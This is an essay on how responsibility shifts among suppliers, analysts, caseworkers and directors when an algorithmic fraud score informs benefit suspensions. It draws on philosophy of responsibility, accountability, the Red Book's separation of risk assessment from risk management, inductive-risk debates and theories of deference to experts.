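# Responsibility Shifting in AI-Assisted Decisions: Those Who Assess Risk, Those Who Decide, and Who Answers

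## Assessing, deciding and answering for a decision

Many consequential decisions involve both an assessor and a decision-maker. An assessor is a person, body or tool that estimates a risk and has no authority to choose the response, such as a radiologist who reads a scan, an engineer who inspects a bridge or a statistical model that scores a loan application. A decision-maker is the person or body with formal authority to choose the response. This division is much older than computing, since ministers and judges relied on expert reports long before they used risk scores. It is useful because people with authority seldom have all the expertise they need, and experts usually have no mandate to decide.

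When a decision based on someone else's risk assessment turns out badly, the assessor can point out that somebody else decided, and the decision-maker can reply that the assessor knew more. Both may be right, and a person who has lost money or liberty may then find nobody willing to explain what happened. Responsibility shifting is the movement of actual or perceived responsibility for a decision to another person, organisation or tool, whether or not anyone intends it. To judge whether a shift is fair, we first need to know what "responsible" means, and people switch between several meanings of the word without noticing.

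### The benefits agency

In an invented case, a government agency pays a weekly benefit to people on low earnings. A director approved the agency's purchase of a tool that scores every claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of fraud. The supplier trained the tool on past fraud investigations. An analyst at the agency set the threshold at 70. Any claim with a higher score goes to a caseworker, with a recommendation to suspend payment while investigators look into it. No suspension takes effect until the caseworker signs it.

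One claimant is a home-care worker whose hours and earnings change from week to week. Her claim scores 83, and the caseworker signs. Her payments stop for seven weeks, and she falls behind on her rent before an investigator finds that she reported all her earnings correctly.

| | Knew | Controlled | Had authority to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | That irregular earnings produce more false flags (a line in the technical manual) | The training data and the design of the score | Sell and update the tool, but not touch any claim |
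| Analyst | That in a trial three in ten claims above 70 were honest | The threshold, and so the number of people flagged | Move the threshold within limits the director had approved |
| Caseworker | The score and the recommendation, but neither the reasons for them nor the trial result | His signature, with about ten minutes for each file and a daily target | Sign or refuse any suspension, and ask for payslips |
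| Director | A two-page summary of the tool, without error rates | Budget, staffing, targets, and the rule that suspension comes before investigation | Buy, restrict or withdraw the tool |

The claimant knew the truth about her earnings. She could appeal, but only once the money had stopped.

### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility" in the 1960s, and much of the later work on technology starts from his list. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the list to machine-learning systems and keeps four senses: causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

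To be causally responsible for an outcome is to be a cause of it, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The score of 83, the threshold of 70, the rule that suspension comes first, and the signature are together enough to stop the payment, but would not be if any one of them were missing. The supplier, the analyst, the director, the caseworker and the tool therefore all count as causes. So do the claimant's irregular hours, though nobody would hold those against her. Causal responsibility alone settles little because it rules out almost no one. People nevertheless hear an accusation in it. NHS England advises its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues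 think people can overstate this worry, since causation is only one of the conditions for blame.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The caseworker's role includes checking a flagged claim before he signs. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. The caseworker's duty meets these conditions poorly. Nobody can test a fraud score in ten minutes with only the number to go on, and every file he stops to question makes his daily target harder to meet.

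*What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI systems, uses a classification of failures that includes responsibilities that nobody assigned, that two parties hold at once, or that nobody communicated. At the agency, nobody is assigned to count wrongful suspensions. The analyst chose 70 on the assumption that caseworkers would ask for payslips in doubtful cases, but no manager had told them to.

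People are morally responsible for something when they can properly be praised or blamed for it, and the usual conditions are control and knowledge. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines someone who knocks over a valuable vase in a friend's hall, either because a running child shoved him into it or because the friend had only just put it behind the door he opened. He helped cause the breakage but is not to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) lists freedom to act as a further condition, and gives reasons to think that computing makes each condition harder to apply. One example, concerning knowledge, is American judges who used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the algorithm produced them, partly because it was proprietary. The caseworker is in much the same position. But ignorance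 excuses a person only if nobody could reasonably have expected him to know. The director could have got the trial result by asking for it, and the analyst already had it.

Duff also distinguishes having to answer for something from being to blame for it. If you come home to find your parked car damaged and a neighbour tells you she drove into it, you can demand an explanation straight away. You cannot fairly blame her yet, because she may have swerved to miss a child. In ordinary moral life people have to answer even for accidents, and they avoid blame only if their answer is good enough. By that standard the caseworker, the analyst, the director and the supplier's managers each owe the claimant an account of their own part, and some of them may have an answer that clears them of blame.

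Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, goes further and argues that theorists have been too preoccupied with blame. For him, responsibility is fundamentally the ability to explain oneself as someone who acts for reasons. One can do this by offering a justification, which claims that the action was right, or an excuse, which admits that it was not but gives good reasons for having been afraid, confused or angry enough to do it. A man who says that the wind blew him sideways does neither, because he explains his movement as one would explain an object's. The caseworker might say, "the system flagged her". If he means that the score was the best evidence he had and that he weighed it, he is offering a justification, perhaps a weak one. If he means that he could only sign, he is describing himself as part of the machinery, which is false because he had the authority to refuse.

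Legal liability is a duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment. Liability and moral fault can each exist without the other. Duff cites an offence of polluting controlled waters that a person commits even if he could not reasonably have known what he was doing. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust. A guest who carelessly breaks the vase deserves some blame but is not guilty of criminal damage in English law, which requires intention or recklessness. In civil law an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong, so the agency might have to pay for the caseworker's negligence if a court found any. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Porter and colleagues that causal responsibility is a necessary condition of liability. *What's my role?* allows for vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. Porter and colleagues' framework also leaves out public law, where a claimant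 contesting a suspension would probably begin.

### Accountability and blame

The claimant could understand all of this and still have nobody to write to, which is the problem accountability addresses. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a minister, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, writing about the European Union, complained that "accountability" had become a name for good government in general, too vague to establish whether a given official was subject to it.

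Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of them, because an actor who risks nothing is only supplying information. The consequences may be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and may come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman often cannot enforce a finding, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency.

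His definition excludes much of what is commonly called accountability. Publishing the tool's error rates on the agency's website would be transparency, which would help but would not give any particular body the job of scrutinising the figures and questioning the director about them. Consulting claimants' groups before the purchase would have been participation, which comes before a decision, whereas accountability looks back at conduct. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adopts the relation between actor and forum and makes standards and a defined process explicit parts of it. Standards matter because an auditor who learns that three in ten flagged claims were honest needs an acceptable figure to compare that with, and the agency never set one. The auditor also needs evidence. According to *Accountability Capture* (2025), any kind of record-keeping can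 support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. If the agency's software stores only the signature, no forum will find out whether the caseworker opened the file.

Bovens observes that in a parliamentary system, accountability runs in the opposite direction to delegation. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each answers to the one before. The caseworker and the director are part of that chain, but the supplier is outside it and answers to the agency under a contract to which the claimant is not a party.

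When many people contributed to a decision, a forum must still choose whom to call to account. This is known as the problem of many hands. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, without finding out who did what. It can call the head of the organisation, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private. It can hold every member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is seldom fair. His example is the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where it matters a great deal whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts, the finance head who condoned them, or a statistician who merely processed data. Or the forum can judge each person by his or her own contribution, which Bovens regards as morally the most adequate approach. This also requires the most information. An outsider looking at the benefits agency, for example, would have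 to find out who had seen the trial result and who had set the daily target.

Blame is resentment, criticism, or a demand for apology or punishment. People can blame whoever seems to deserve it without a forum or findings, and they are sometimes wrong. A reporter who takes up the claimant's story will find the caseworker's signature on the suspension letter long before finding the analyst's trial report.

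### Down, sideways, and up or out

Suppose the director tells that reporter that a trained member of staff reviews every suspension. The statement is true, but it shifts attention away from the purchase, the target and the missing checks, and down to the caseworker, who had the least information. The listener may confuse two kinds of responsibility, inferring from the caseworker's job of reviewing the claim (role responsibility) that he could have known better (moral responsibility). The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way for an automated system he or she barely controlled a "moral crumple zone".

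A sideways shift moves responsibility to the tool or to an adviser. The caseworker mentions the recommendation on his screen, or the agency's press office talks of a computer error. Porter and colleagues hold that nobody can transfer moral duties to an AI system, because such a system is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise, as a moral agent can. Philosophers disagree about that reason, but the agency's case does not depend on it, because the tool owes no one an account and an apology from it would be of no use to the claimant. A human fraud consultant who wrote a careless recommendation, however, can answer for it and can deserve blame, so a sideways shift towards a person may be partly fair.

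Responsibility can also shift up the hierarchy or outside the agency. The caseworker says he was following the director's policy, the director says the supplier sold a defective product, and the supplier's lawyer replies that the agency chose the threshold. This often corrects a downward shift, since the people upstream did have knowledge and control. But it can go too far. The caseworker could have asked for payslips, and the policy doesn't explain why he signed, since it left him free to refuse.

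This can happen without anyone planning it. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), on Canada's algorithmic system for sorting visa applications, draws on earlier research which found that such systems often moved discretion between people and stages without eliminating it, and so could obscure who was responsible. The same happened at the benefits agency. Before the purchase, caseworkers decided whom to suspect. Afterwards, the analyst made most of that choice for thousands of people at once by setting one number, but the letters still carried the caseworkers' names.

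### Legitimate delegation

An agency with a million claims has to delegate work, and doing so is not in itself a way of escaping responsibility. Whether it becomes one depends on what the delegator keeps. The Gambling Commission's *Corporate Governance Framework* lets the British regulator's board delegate specified matters to its members or staff, within a clear framework of control, while the board stays accountable for everything the organisation does. Under the Queensland Government's *Delegations* guidance, a government board may delegate a power only if the relevant legislation permits it, and may not authorise others to do what the board itself has no authority to do.

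Delegation can also be a way to shift responsibility. *Principals, agents and passing the buck*, a 2021 post on the LSE's blog, recalls Machiavelli's admiration for Cesare Borgia, who in 1502 let the blame for his cruelties fall on his Spanish minister. The minister was executed, apparently with public approval, and so answered for the policy in Borgia's place.

A legitimate delegator keeps the duty to choose well, to supervise and to answer. The director of the benefits agency was entitled to buy a fraud tool and leave suspensions to caseworkers. But choosing well meant asking for the tool's error rate before signing the contract. Supervising meant having someone reopen a sample of suspensions every month, and raising the threshold or withdrawing the tool if too many proved wrong. Answering meant defending the purchase as her own decision to any body entitled to question it. She did none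 of these things, and when the claimant's solicitor wrote to her, she forwarded the letter to the caseworker's manager. Even if she had done them all, the caseworker would still have had to explain his signature, because a delegate answers as well as the delegator.

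## Whether risk assessment can be kept apart from the decision

The director of the benefits agency might defend herself by saying that the supplier and the analyst handled the facts about fraud, while her staff decided what to do about it. The supplier could likewise say that it only estimated a risk. Both defences work only if facts can be separated from choices. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether they can, and in the early 1980s the question reached the US Congress.

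### The Red Book

Around 1980, critics attacked American agencies' decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation, asbestos and other substances. Some suspected officials of slanting the science to support what they already wanted to do, and proposed moving the scientific work to a body outside the agencies. Congress asked for a study first. In 1983 the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, published that study as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which most people in the field call the Red Book.

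In the opening chapter, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the committee defined risk assessment as the characterisation of the harm to health that people may suffer from exposure to an environmental hazard. It has four steps:

1. Hazard identification asks whether a substance can cause a condition such as cancer at all. The evidence comes from studies of exposed people, animal experiments, quick laboratory tests and comparisons with the molecules of known carcinogens.
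2. Dose-response assessment estimates how the frequency of the condition changes with the dose. This usually means extrapolating from large doses in rats or mice to small doses in people.
3. Exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people encounter, how often and for how long, and which people they are.
4. Risk characterisation combines the dose-response and exposure estimates into a statement of how much illness to expect, with the uncertainties.

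Risk management means comparing possible regulations and choosing one. Officials consider politics, economics and engineering, and make value judgements about how much risk is acceptable and how much it is reasonable to spend on reducing it.

The committee thought the four steps were only partly science. It listed points in an assessment where the evidence is insufficient and the assessor must choose among several scientifically plausible ways to continue. It counted 25 of these in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. An assessor has to decide, for example, whether benign tumours in rats count as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. Some benign tumours probably turn malignant and others probably don't, and counting them all usually makes the chemical look more dangerous.

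The choice of a mathematical model can matter even more. An earlier Academy study used three models to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine compound that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the largest was ninety times the smallest. Experiments could not show which model was right. The largest animal study on record had used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, whereas regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

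When the science doesn't favour any option, an assessor may pick the most cautious one. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and pointed out that they have policy implications even when a scientist makes them. An agency might use cautious options for every chemical, or only for the chemicals it already wanted to regulate, with lenient options for the rest. In the second case, the decision to regulate would drive the assessment that was supposed to inform it.

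In the Red Book, the National Academies committee advised against putting assessors and regulators in different organisations, although people often remember the book as proposing this. In the final chapter, *Recommendations*, the committee asked agencies to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. It recommended that an agency publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate a substance, distinguishing the scientific basis of its conclusions from the policy basis, and that independent scientists review the assessment before any major action or major decision not to act.

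The committee had several reasons for leaving assessors inside the agencies. Assessors need to know which regulations are under consideration, because they cannot calculate how much exposure would remain under a new limit without knowing the limit. The official who decides needs to talk to the assessors to understand how good the evidence is and how far the result depends on their assumptions. Isolated assessors might also deliver their work late or in an unusable form, and reorganisation would be disruptive. Above all, the committee thought the basic problem was a lack of knowledge about the hazards, which moving assessors out of the agencies would not fix.

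The National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment* looked for evidence that separating risk assessment from regulation worked. It compared arrangements ranging from a single office that did both to a research institute that assessed workplace hazards while a different agency set the standards. It found no clear evidence that the influence of policy on assessments depended on the degree of separation. Because the review covered only a few agencies, mostly in the 1970s, it is weak evidence that separation makes no difference. Separation can also be hard to achieve. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, one of the examples in the review, tried to have one office assess carcinogens and another draft the standards, but it was so short of staff that the same people ended up doing both jobs.

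D. Warner North, a member of the committee, said a decade later in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the Red Book had advocated "conceptual distinction, not separation". He added that one could argue practice had since gone too far in separating risk assessment from the decision.

The committee also recommended that the reviewers' criticisms not bind the agency, because the agency had to keep authority over its own actions and state its own reasons. An agency that had to adopt a panel's findings could answer complaints by saying that the panel had made the decision.

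### Rudner's argument

The Red Book committee located policy judgements at the points where scientific evidence runs out. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, had argued thirty years earlier that value judgements are part of accepting any scientific hypothesis. ("Qua" means "in the capacity of".) He did not rely on the fact that scientists choose their topics, or that they have biases like everyone else. An opponent can reply that the choice of topic comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist keeps bias out. Rudner's argument is about a step in the scientific method itself:

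1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, it would be to be mistaken.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

We would want to be very sure before accepting the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of some toxic ingredient, since people might die if we were wrong. We can accept the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects on much weaker evidence. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not required a higher one.

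The same choice is easy to see in statistical tests. When a treatment has no effect, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level will still indicate an effect about one time in twenty. Researchers use that level by convention, and statistical theory does not imply that it gives the right rate of false alarms.

Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and letting other people decide whether that is enough. A scientist who determines that the probability is 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and if accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, so does accepting that one.

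### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether the evidence is good enough depends on how someone intends to use the vaccine, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. The same probability could be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children.

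A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore fail either the doctor or the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, since it would be the wrong standard for the vet. With a general scientific law the difficulty is worse, because people will rely on the law in a great variety of situations, with very different costs of error. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist should give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each weigh the consequences. (He allowed that the scientist could also make a separate decision for each of them.)

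This division of labour appeals to anyone who cares about who answers for what. Assessors would supply probabilities, and the people with the authority to judge which mistakes are worse would still do so.

Jeffrey acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that it would be hard to follow in practice even with one. He also acknowledged that it does not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. He conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to his view, but he did not think they could save Rudner's. He answered Rudner's point about accepting that the probability is 0.7 by saying that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses.

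Jeffrey seems to be right about a scientist's beliefs. I can be fairly confident that it will rain without accepting a theory about exactly how confident I am. But an assessor who writes 0.7 in a report has also stopped checking and offered the figure for others to use. Whether she should have spent another month checking depends partly on how others will use the figure, and so on how bad a mistake would be.

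### Later answers

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that these advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons, which concern the form in which they must communicate their results and the difference between private and public decisions. To illustrate the point about form, suppose the evidence on a claim at the benefits agency supports any probability of fraud from 0.55 to 0.8, but the caseworker's screen has room for only one number. Whoever enters that number must decide whether it would be worse to err high or low.

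The philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free advice by proposing that advisers hedge. If the evidence doesn't support a single number, the adviser can report the whole range, or say that nobody knows. A claim that is cautious enough will be beyond reasonable doubt however serious one thinks an error would be, so an adviser can assert it without taking a side on that question. This would work for the claim in my example if somebody redesigned the screen. But a range from 0.1 to 0.9, though very safe to assert, is no help to a caseworker. Hedging also requires the adviser to know where the doubtful choices were, and many of them occur long before anyone writes a report.

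Heather Douglas examines these earlier choices in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists run the same kind of risk when they choose a method, classify their data or interpret the results.

Her main example is a dioxin study that Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978 and regulators relied on heavily. The researchers fed dioxin to rats for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three readings of the same slides gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some abnormalities, even with new standards meant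 to make this clearer, and settled the matter by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their re-evaluation.

A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as cancer will tend to overstate the danger of dioxin, which may burden industry with needless rules, while counting them all as harmless will tend to understate the danger and may harm the public. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, since any leaning would then affect treated and untreated rats alike. It could not fully work here because the higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers, and most of the doubtful growths were in those rats. More rats would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

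For Douglas, values come in when the evidence leaves a classification open and the pathologist must still choose. They are not evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe gives her no reason to see a healthy cell. Against Jeffrey, Douglas argues that officials cannot weigh risks that scientists took earlier and never reported, so scientists who can foresee the consequences of an error must consider them. A defender of Jeffrey could ask each pathologist to report a probability of cancer for every slide. That would help with the doubtful slides, but a study involves many such choices, and I doubt that anyone could attach a probability to each one and carry it through the analysis to the regulator.

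### How sure is sure enough

Jeffrey's division of labour leaves the decision-maker with a probability and two possible mistakes, and a short calculation shows how they combine. The benefits agency can suspend payment on a claim or keep paying. Let p be the probability that the claim is fraudulent. Let C_FP be how much worse it is to suspend an honest claimant (a false positive) than to pay her, and let C_FN be how much worse it is to pay a fraudulent claimant (a false negative) than to suspend payment.

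If the agency suspends, it makes a mistake only when the claimant is honest, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of suspending is therefore (1 − p) × C_FP. If it keeps paying, it makes a mistake only when the claim is fraudulent, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Suspending is better when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN). The agency should therefore suspend when

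p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a special case of the rule Jeffrey used, that the rational choice is the one with the greater expected value. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The table gives the threshold for three ratios and applies each threshold to a claim with a 0.7 probability of fraud.

| Cost of suspending an honest claimant, against paying a fraudulent one | Suspend if the probability of fraud exceeds | Expected cost of suspending at 0.7 | Expected cost of paying at 0.7 | Better choice at 0.7 |
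|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Pay |
| 1 to 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Suspend |
| 1 to 4 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | Suspend |

The evidence about the claim is the same in every row. Someone who thinks a claimant's rent arrears are far worse than a few weeks of overpayment, most of which the agency can recover, will want a ratio like 9 to 1. A minister alarmed by organised fraud may want 1 to 4. The supplier's statisticians have no special expertise in choosing between these ratios.

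In the trial, three in ten claims above the agency's cutoff score of 70 were honest, so a flagged claim had on average about a 0.7 probability of being fraudulent. A score of 70 need not itself mean a probability of 0.7, and claims just above the cutoff were presumably less likely to be fraudulent than the average flagged claim. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the agency should have kept paying the average flagged claimant.

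We can also work backwards from a threshold to find how an agency weighs the two errors. Suppose a score gives the true probability of fraud, and the agency suspends everyone above 0.7. That threshold implies a ratio of 7 to 3, so suspending an honest person counts as a little over twice as bad as paying a fraudulent one. The agency's decisions reflect this ratio even if the analyst who set the threshold never thought about it, or chose it to keep the caseload manageable.

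The rule adds a claimant's losses to the agency's as though they were interchangeable, and the law may forbid suspension without proper evidence even when the rule favours it. The rule also compares only two options at a time. Asking for payslips takes an honest claimant perhaps an hour, so a ratio of 1 to 4 might be reasonable for that request, which gives a threshold of 0.2. A claim with a probability of 0.4 would then justify asking for payslips but not stopping payments, where the ratio is 9 to 1. The agency would be using one probability for two decisions, as the doctor and vet do in Jeffrey's example.

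### When the supplier reports only "high risk"

Suppose the supplier updates the tool so that caseworkers see the words "high risk" instead of a score of 83. Someone at the supplier had to choose the cutoff for that label. If caseworkers suspend whenever the label appears, that cutoff is the agency's threshold, and the supplier has decided how bad it is to suspend an honest person.

The caseworker still signs and can still refuse, so formally he makes the decision. But even if the director has a view of the costs and has told him, he cannot apply it, because the label may stand for a probability of 0.25 or of 0.95. He could recover some of the missing information by asking for payslips. Otherwise, he can only follow the label or ignore it. Research on judges suggests that labels can also influence readers in other ways. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice had to consider when producing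 a credit score amounts to making the decision.

So the supplier cannot truthfully say that it only assessed risk. It made a value judgement that it had no authority to make, and it owes an explanation for it. The director let this happen by buying a label without asking what it meant. If the supplier had offered several cutoffs with the error rates for each, and she had chosen one, the judgement would have been hers.

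### Whether a bare probability is enough

If the supplier reported "0.7" instead of "high risk", the agency would regain the choice of threshold, which is a real gain. But the supplier would still have chosen which outcome the 0.7 refers to.

It had to choose which outcome to count as fraud. "Fraud" might mean that a court would convict the claimant, that an investigator would conclude she had lied, or that her reported earnings would not match her employer's records. The home-care worker, whose hours change every week, could be very unlikely to be convicted but likely to have mismatched earnings. A caseworker who reads "fraud: 0.7" will probably assume the score refers to lying.

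The supplier also chose the data and trained the tool on past investigations, which covered only people someone had already suspected. If investigators used to pick out claimants with irregular earnings, the records will contain more fraud by those claimants than by others who cheated just as often but were never investigated. When a case ended with a repayment and no finding, someone had to choose whether to record it as fraud, the same problem the pathologists had with their doubtful slides.

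A risk estimate also depends on the period it covers. Suppose a claimant has a 2 per cent chance of committing fraud in any given month, regardless of what happened in earlier months. The chance that she will do so at least once in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5 per cent. With a threshold of 0.2, the yearly figure would justify action but the monthly figure would not, though both describe the same person. A careful official would adjust the ratio of costs because a year's fraud costs more than a month's, but she can do this only if she knows which period the number covers.

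Scientific advice to governments raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to the abstract of a talk at the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting, scientists help select the actions, possible states of the world and outcomes worth considering, which goes well beyond reporting how confident they are in hypotheses that policymakers have specified. The talk's main example is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In its latest assessment, the IPCC acknowledges that social values are implicit in many of the choices involved in producing and communicating climate information (quoted in Majszak 2025).

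The director could have made some of these choices herself. Before the supplier began training, she could have told it that by "fraud" she meant a deliberate false statement, and that she wanted the probability for the current payment period. The Red Book committee feared that such conversations would stop if assessors worked in isolation. She can hardly classify each doubtful file from years ago, so the supplier will have to do that and record the rule it used clearly enough for an outsider to challenge it.

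## When following expert or algorithmic advice hands over the decision

The caseworker still has a problem even if the supplier defines fraud carefully and reports an honest probability. He has ten minutes and a few impressions of the file, while the score draws on thousands of past investigations, so he may make more mistakes if he trusts his impressions over the score. He might therefore argue that a conscientious person in his position would follow the tool, and that nobody should blame him for a suspension when he chose the most reliable option available.

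Deference means adopting someone else's judgement because of its source, without weighing the reasons for it oneself. There is a good argument for deference, but to defend himself the caseworker must argue first from the tool's reliability to what he should believe, and then from what he should believe to who is responsible for the suspension.

### The case for deferring

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2018) discusses an argument that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out in the 1980s, which she calls the Track Record Argument. Raz imagines knowing that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does over some range of cases. He makes up his own mind in each case, but gives the authority's view some extra weight when they disagree. If the extra weight changes his mind, he is wrong only as often as the authority, but if it doesn't, he still makes mistakes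 at his old rate. He would therefore do better to adopt the authority's view every time.

Suppose the caseworker alone would judge 70 claims in 100 correctly, the tool judges 90 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they are both right about 63 claims and both wrong about 3. Only the tool is right about 27, and only the caseworker is right about 7, so they disagree about 34. If he always sides with the tool, he gets 90 right. If he keeps his own view in a random half of the disagreements, he gets 63 plus half of 34, or 80.

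In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) bases a theory of belief on Raz's account of political authority. On her view, an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons for or against that belief, rather than adding to them. She calls this pre-emption. A driver who stops at a red light still knows that he is late, but he does not weigh his lateness against the light. I am justified in treating someone as an authority in this way if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself.

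Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green three times out of four and red otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to predict green on three quarters of the trials, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time if they can't tell which flashes will be red (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey thinks we should never treat experts the way Zagzebski recommends. Lackey sees an expert as an adviser whose testimony is evidence, often very strong, to weigh with everything else we know. She points out that we can always follow an expert without pre-emption, that is, without setting our other reasons aside. If the expert's testimony outweighs those reasons every time, we will reach the same conclusions as someone who set them aside.

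She also denies that always following an authority is the best policy. Raz assumed that no other relevant information was available. Someone who follows an authority except when he knows it is wrong will do better than someone who always follows it. Suppose the caseworker in the example departs from the tool on only four claims, where payslips seem to settle the matter, and is right about three. He then gets 92 claims right instead of 90.

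Zagzebski accepts that an outrageous statement can show that someone is not an authority after all. If my doctor tells me to take 4,000 pills an hour, I should stop treating him as a guide to my health. Lackey asks how I could recognise the advice as outrageous if I had set aside everything else I knew about pills. To notice that it is absurd, I have to compare it with my background knowledge, which is already a kind of weighing. Lackey seems to be right. Raz's argument is still a good warning to anyone with only a vague feeling that the expert is mistaken, because people who weigh evidence badly can lose much of what the expert offers.

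Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI systems that outperform experts, and sides with the weighing view. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, and a colleague can often reconstruct her reasoning. An opaque model gives its user no such signs, so a good record may persuade him that it has already taken account of whatever he noticed. Lange proposes that users withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

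- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In all other cases, Lange's user defers, so in everyday work Lange's view may lead to much the same conduct as Zagzebski's. The two views differ when the user can recognise an exception, which depends heavily on what other people have told him. According to the supplier's manual at the benefits agency, irregular earnings produced more false flags, which is the kind of recurring error Lange has in mind, but the caseworker never saw the manual.

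### From believing the expert to acting on the advice

Even if the caseworker ought to believe the score, he may still be responsible for the suspension. Whether to stop the money also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, so he could fully accept the score and still ask for payslips first.

People who defer also make a judgement of their own. Zagzebski argues that believing on authority is compatible with governing oneself, and even follows from it, because the person who defers has conscientiously judged the source to be more reliable than she is. Others can fairly ask that person to justify the judgement. The caseworker, who never saw the tool's error rates, could offer little justification.

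Reasonable deference can still excuse a good deal. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug based on a competent laboratory's report, but the laboratory has mixed up two samples. If the drug harms the patient, she helped cause that harm and owes the patient an explanation. But she may well be fully excused, and the blame for the factual mistake belongs with the laboratory. Her excuse would be much weaker if the report had contradicted something in plain view, or if she had known that the laboratory often mixed up samples. Trusting the laboratory would not excuse her for choosing a dangerous drug when a safer one would have worked, because the laboratory gave no advice about which drug to choose.

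In another of Lackey's medical examples, an oncologist called Matilda is away when a patient's scans arrive. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this on to the patient. Lackey accepts that Matilda knows the diagnosis is correct, but argues that she is still in no position to assert it as an expert because she could not answer the patient's questions about it.

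Lackey writes about assertion, but the point also applies to decisions. Someone who signs a suspension because of a score she cannot explain may be right, and may have had good reason to trust the score. But she would have to find someone who knew more before she could tell the claimant why the agency singled out this claim.

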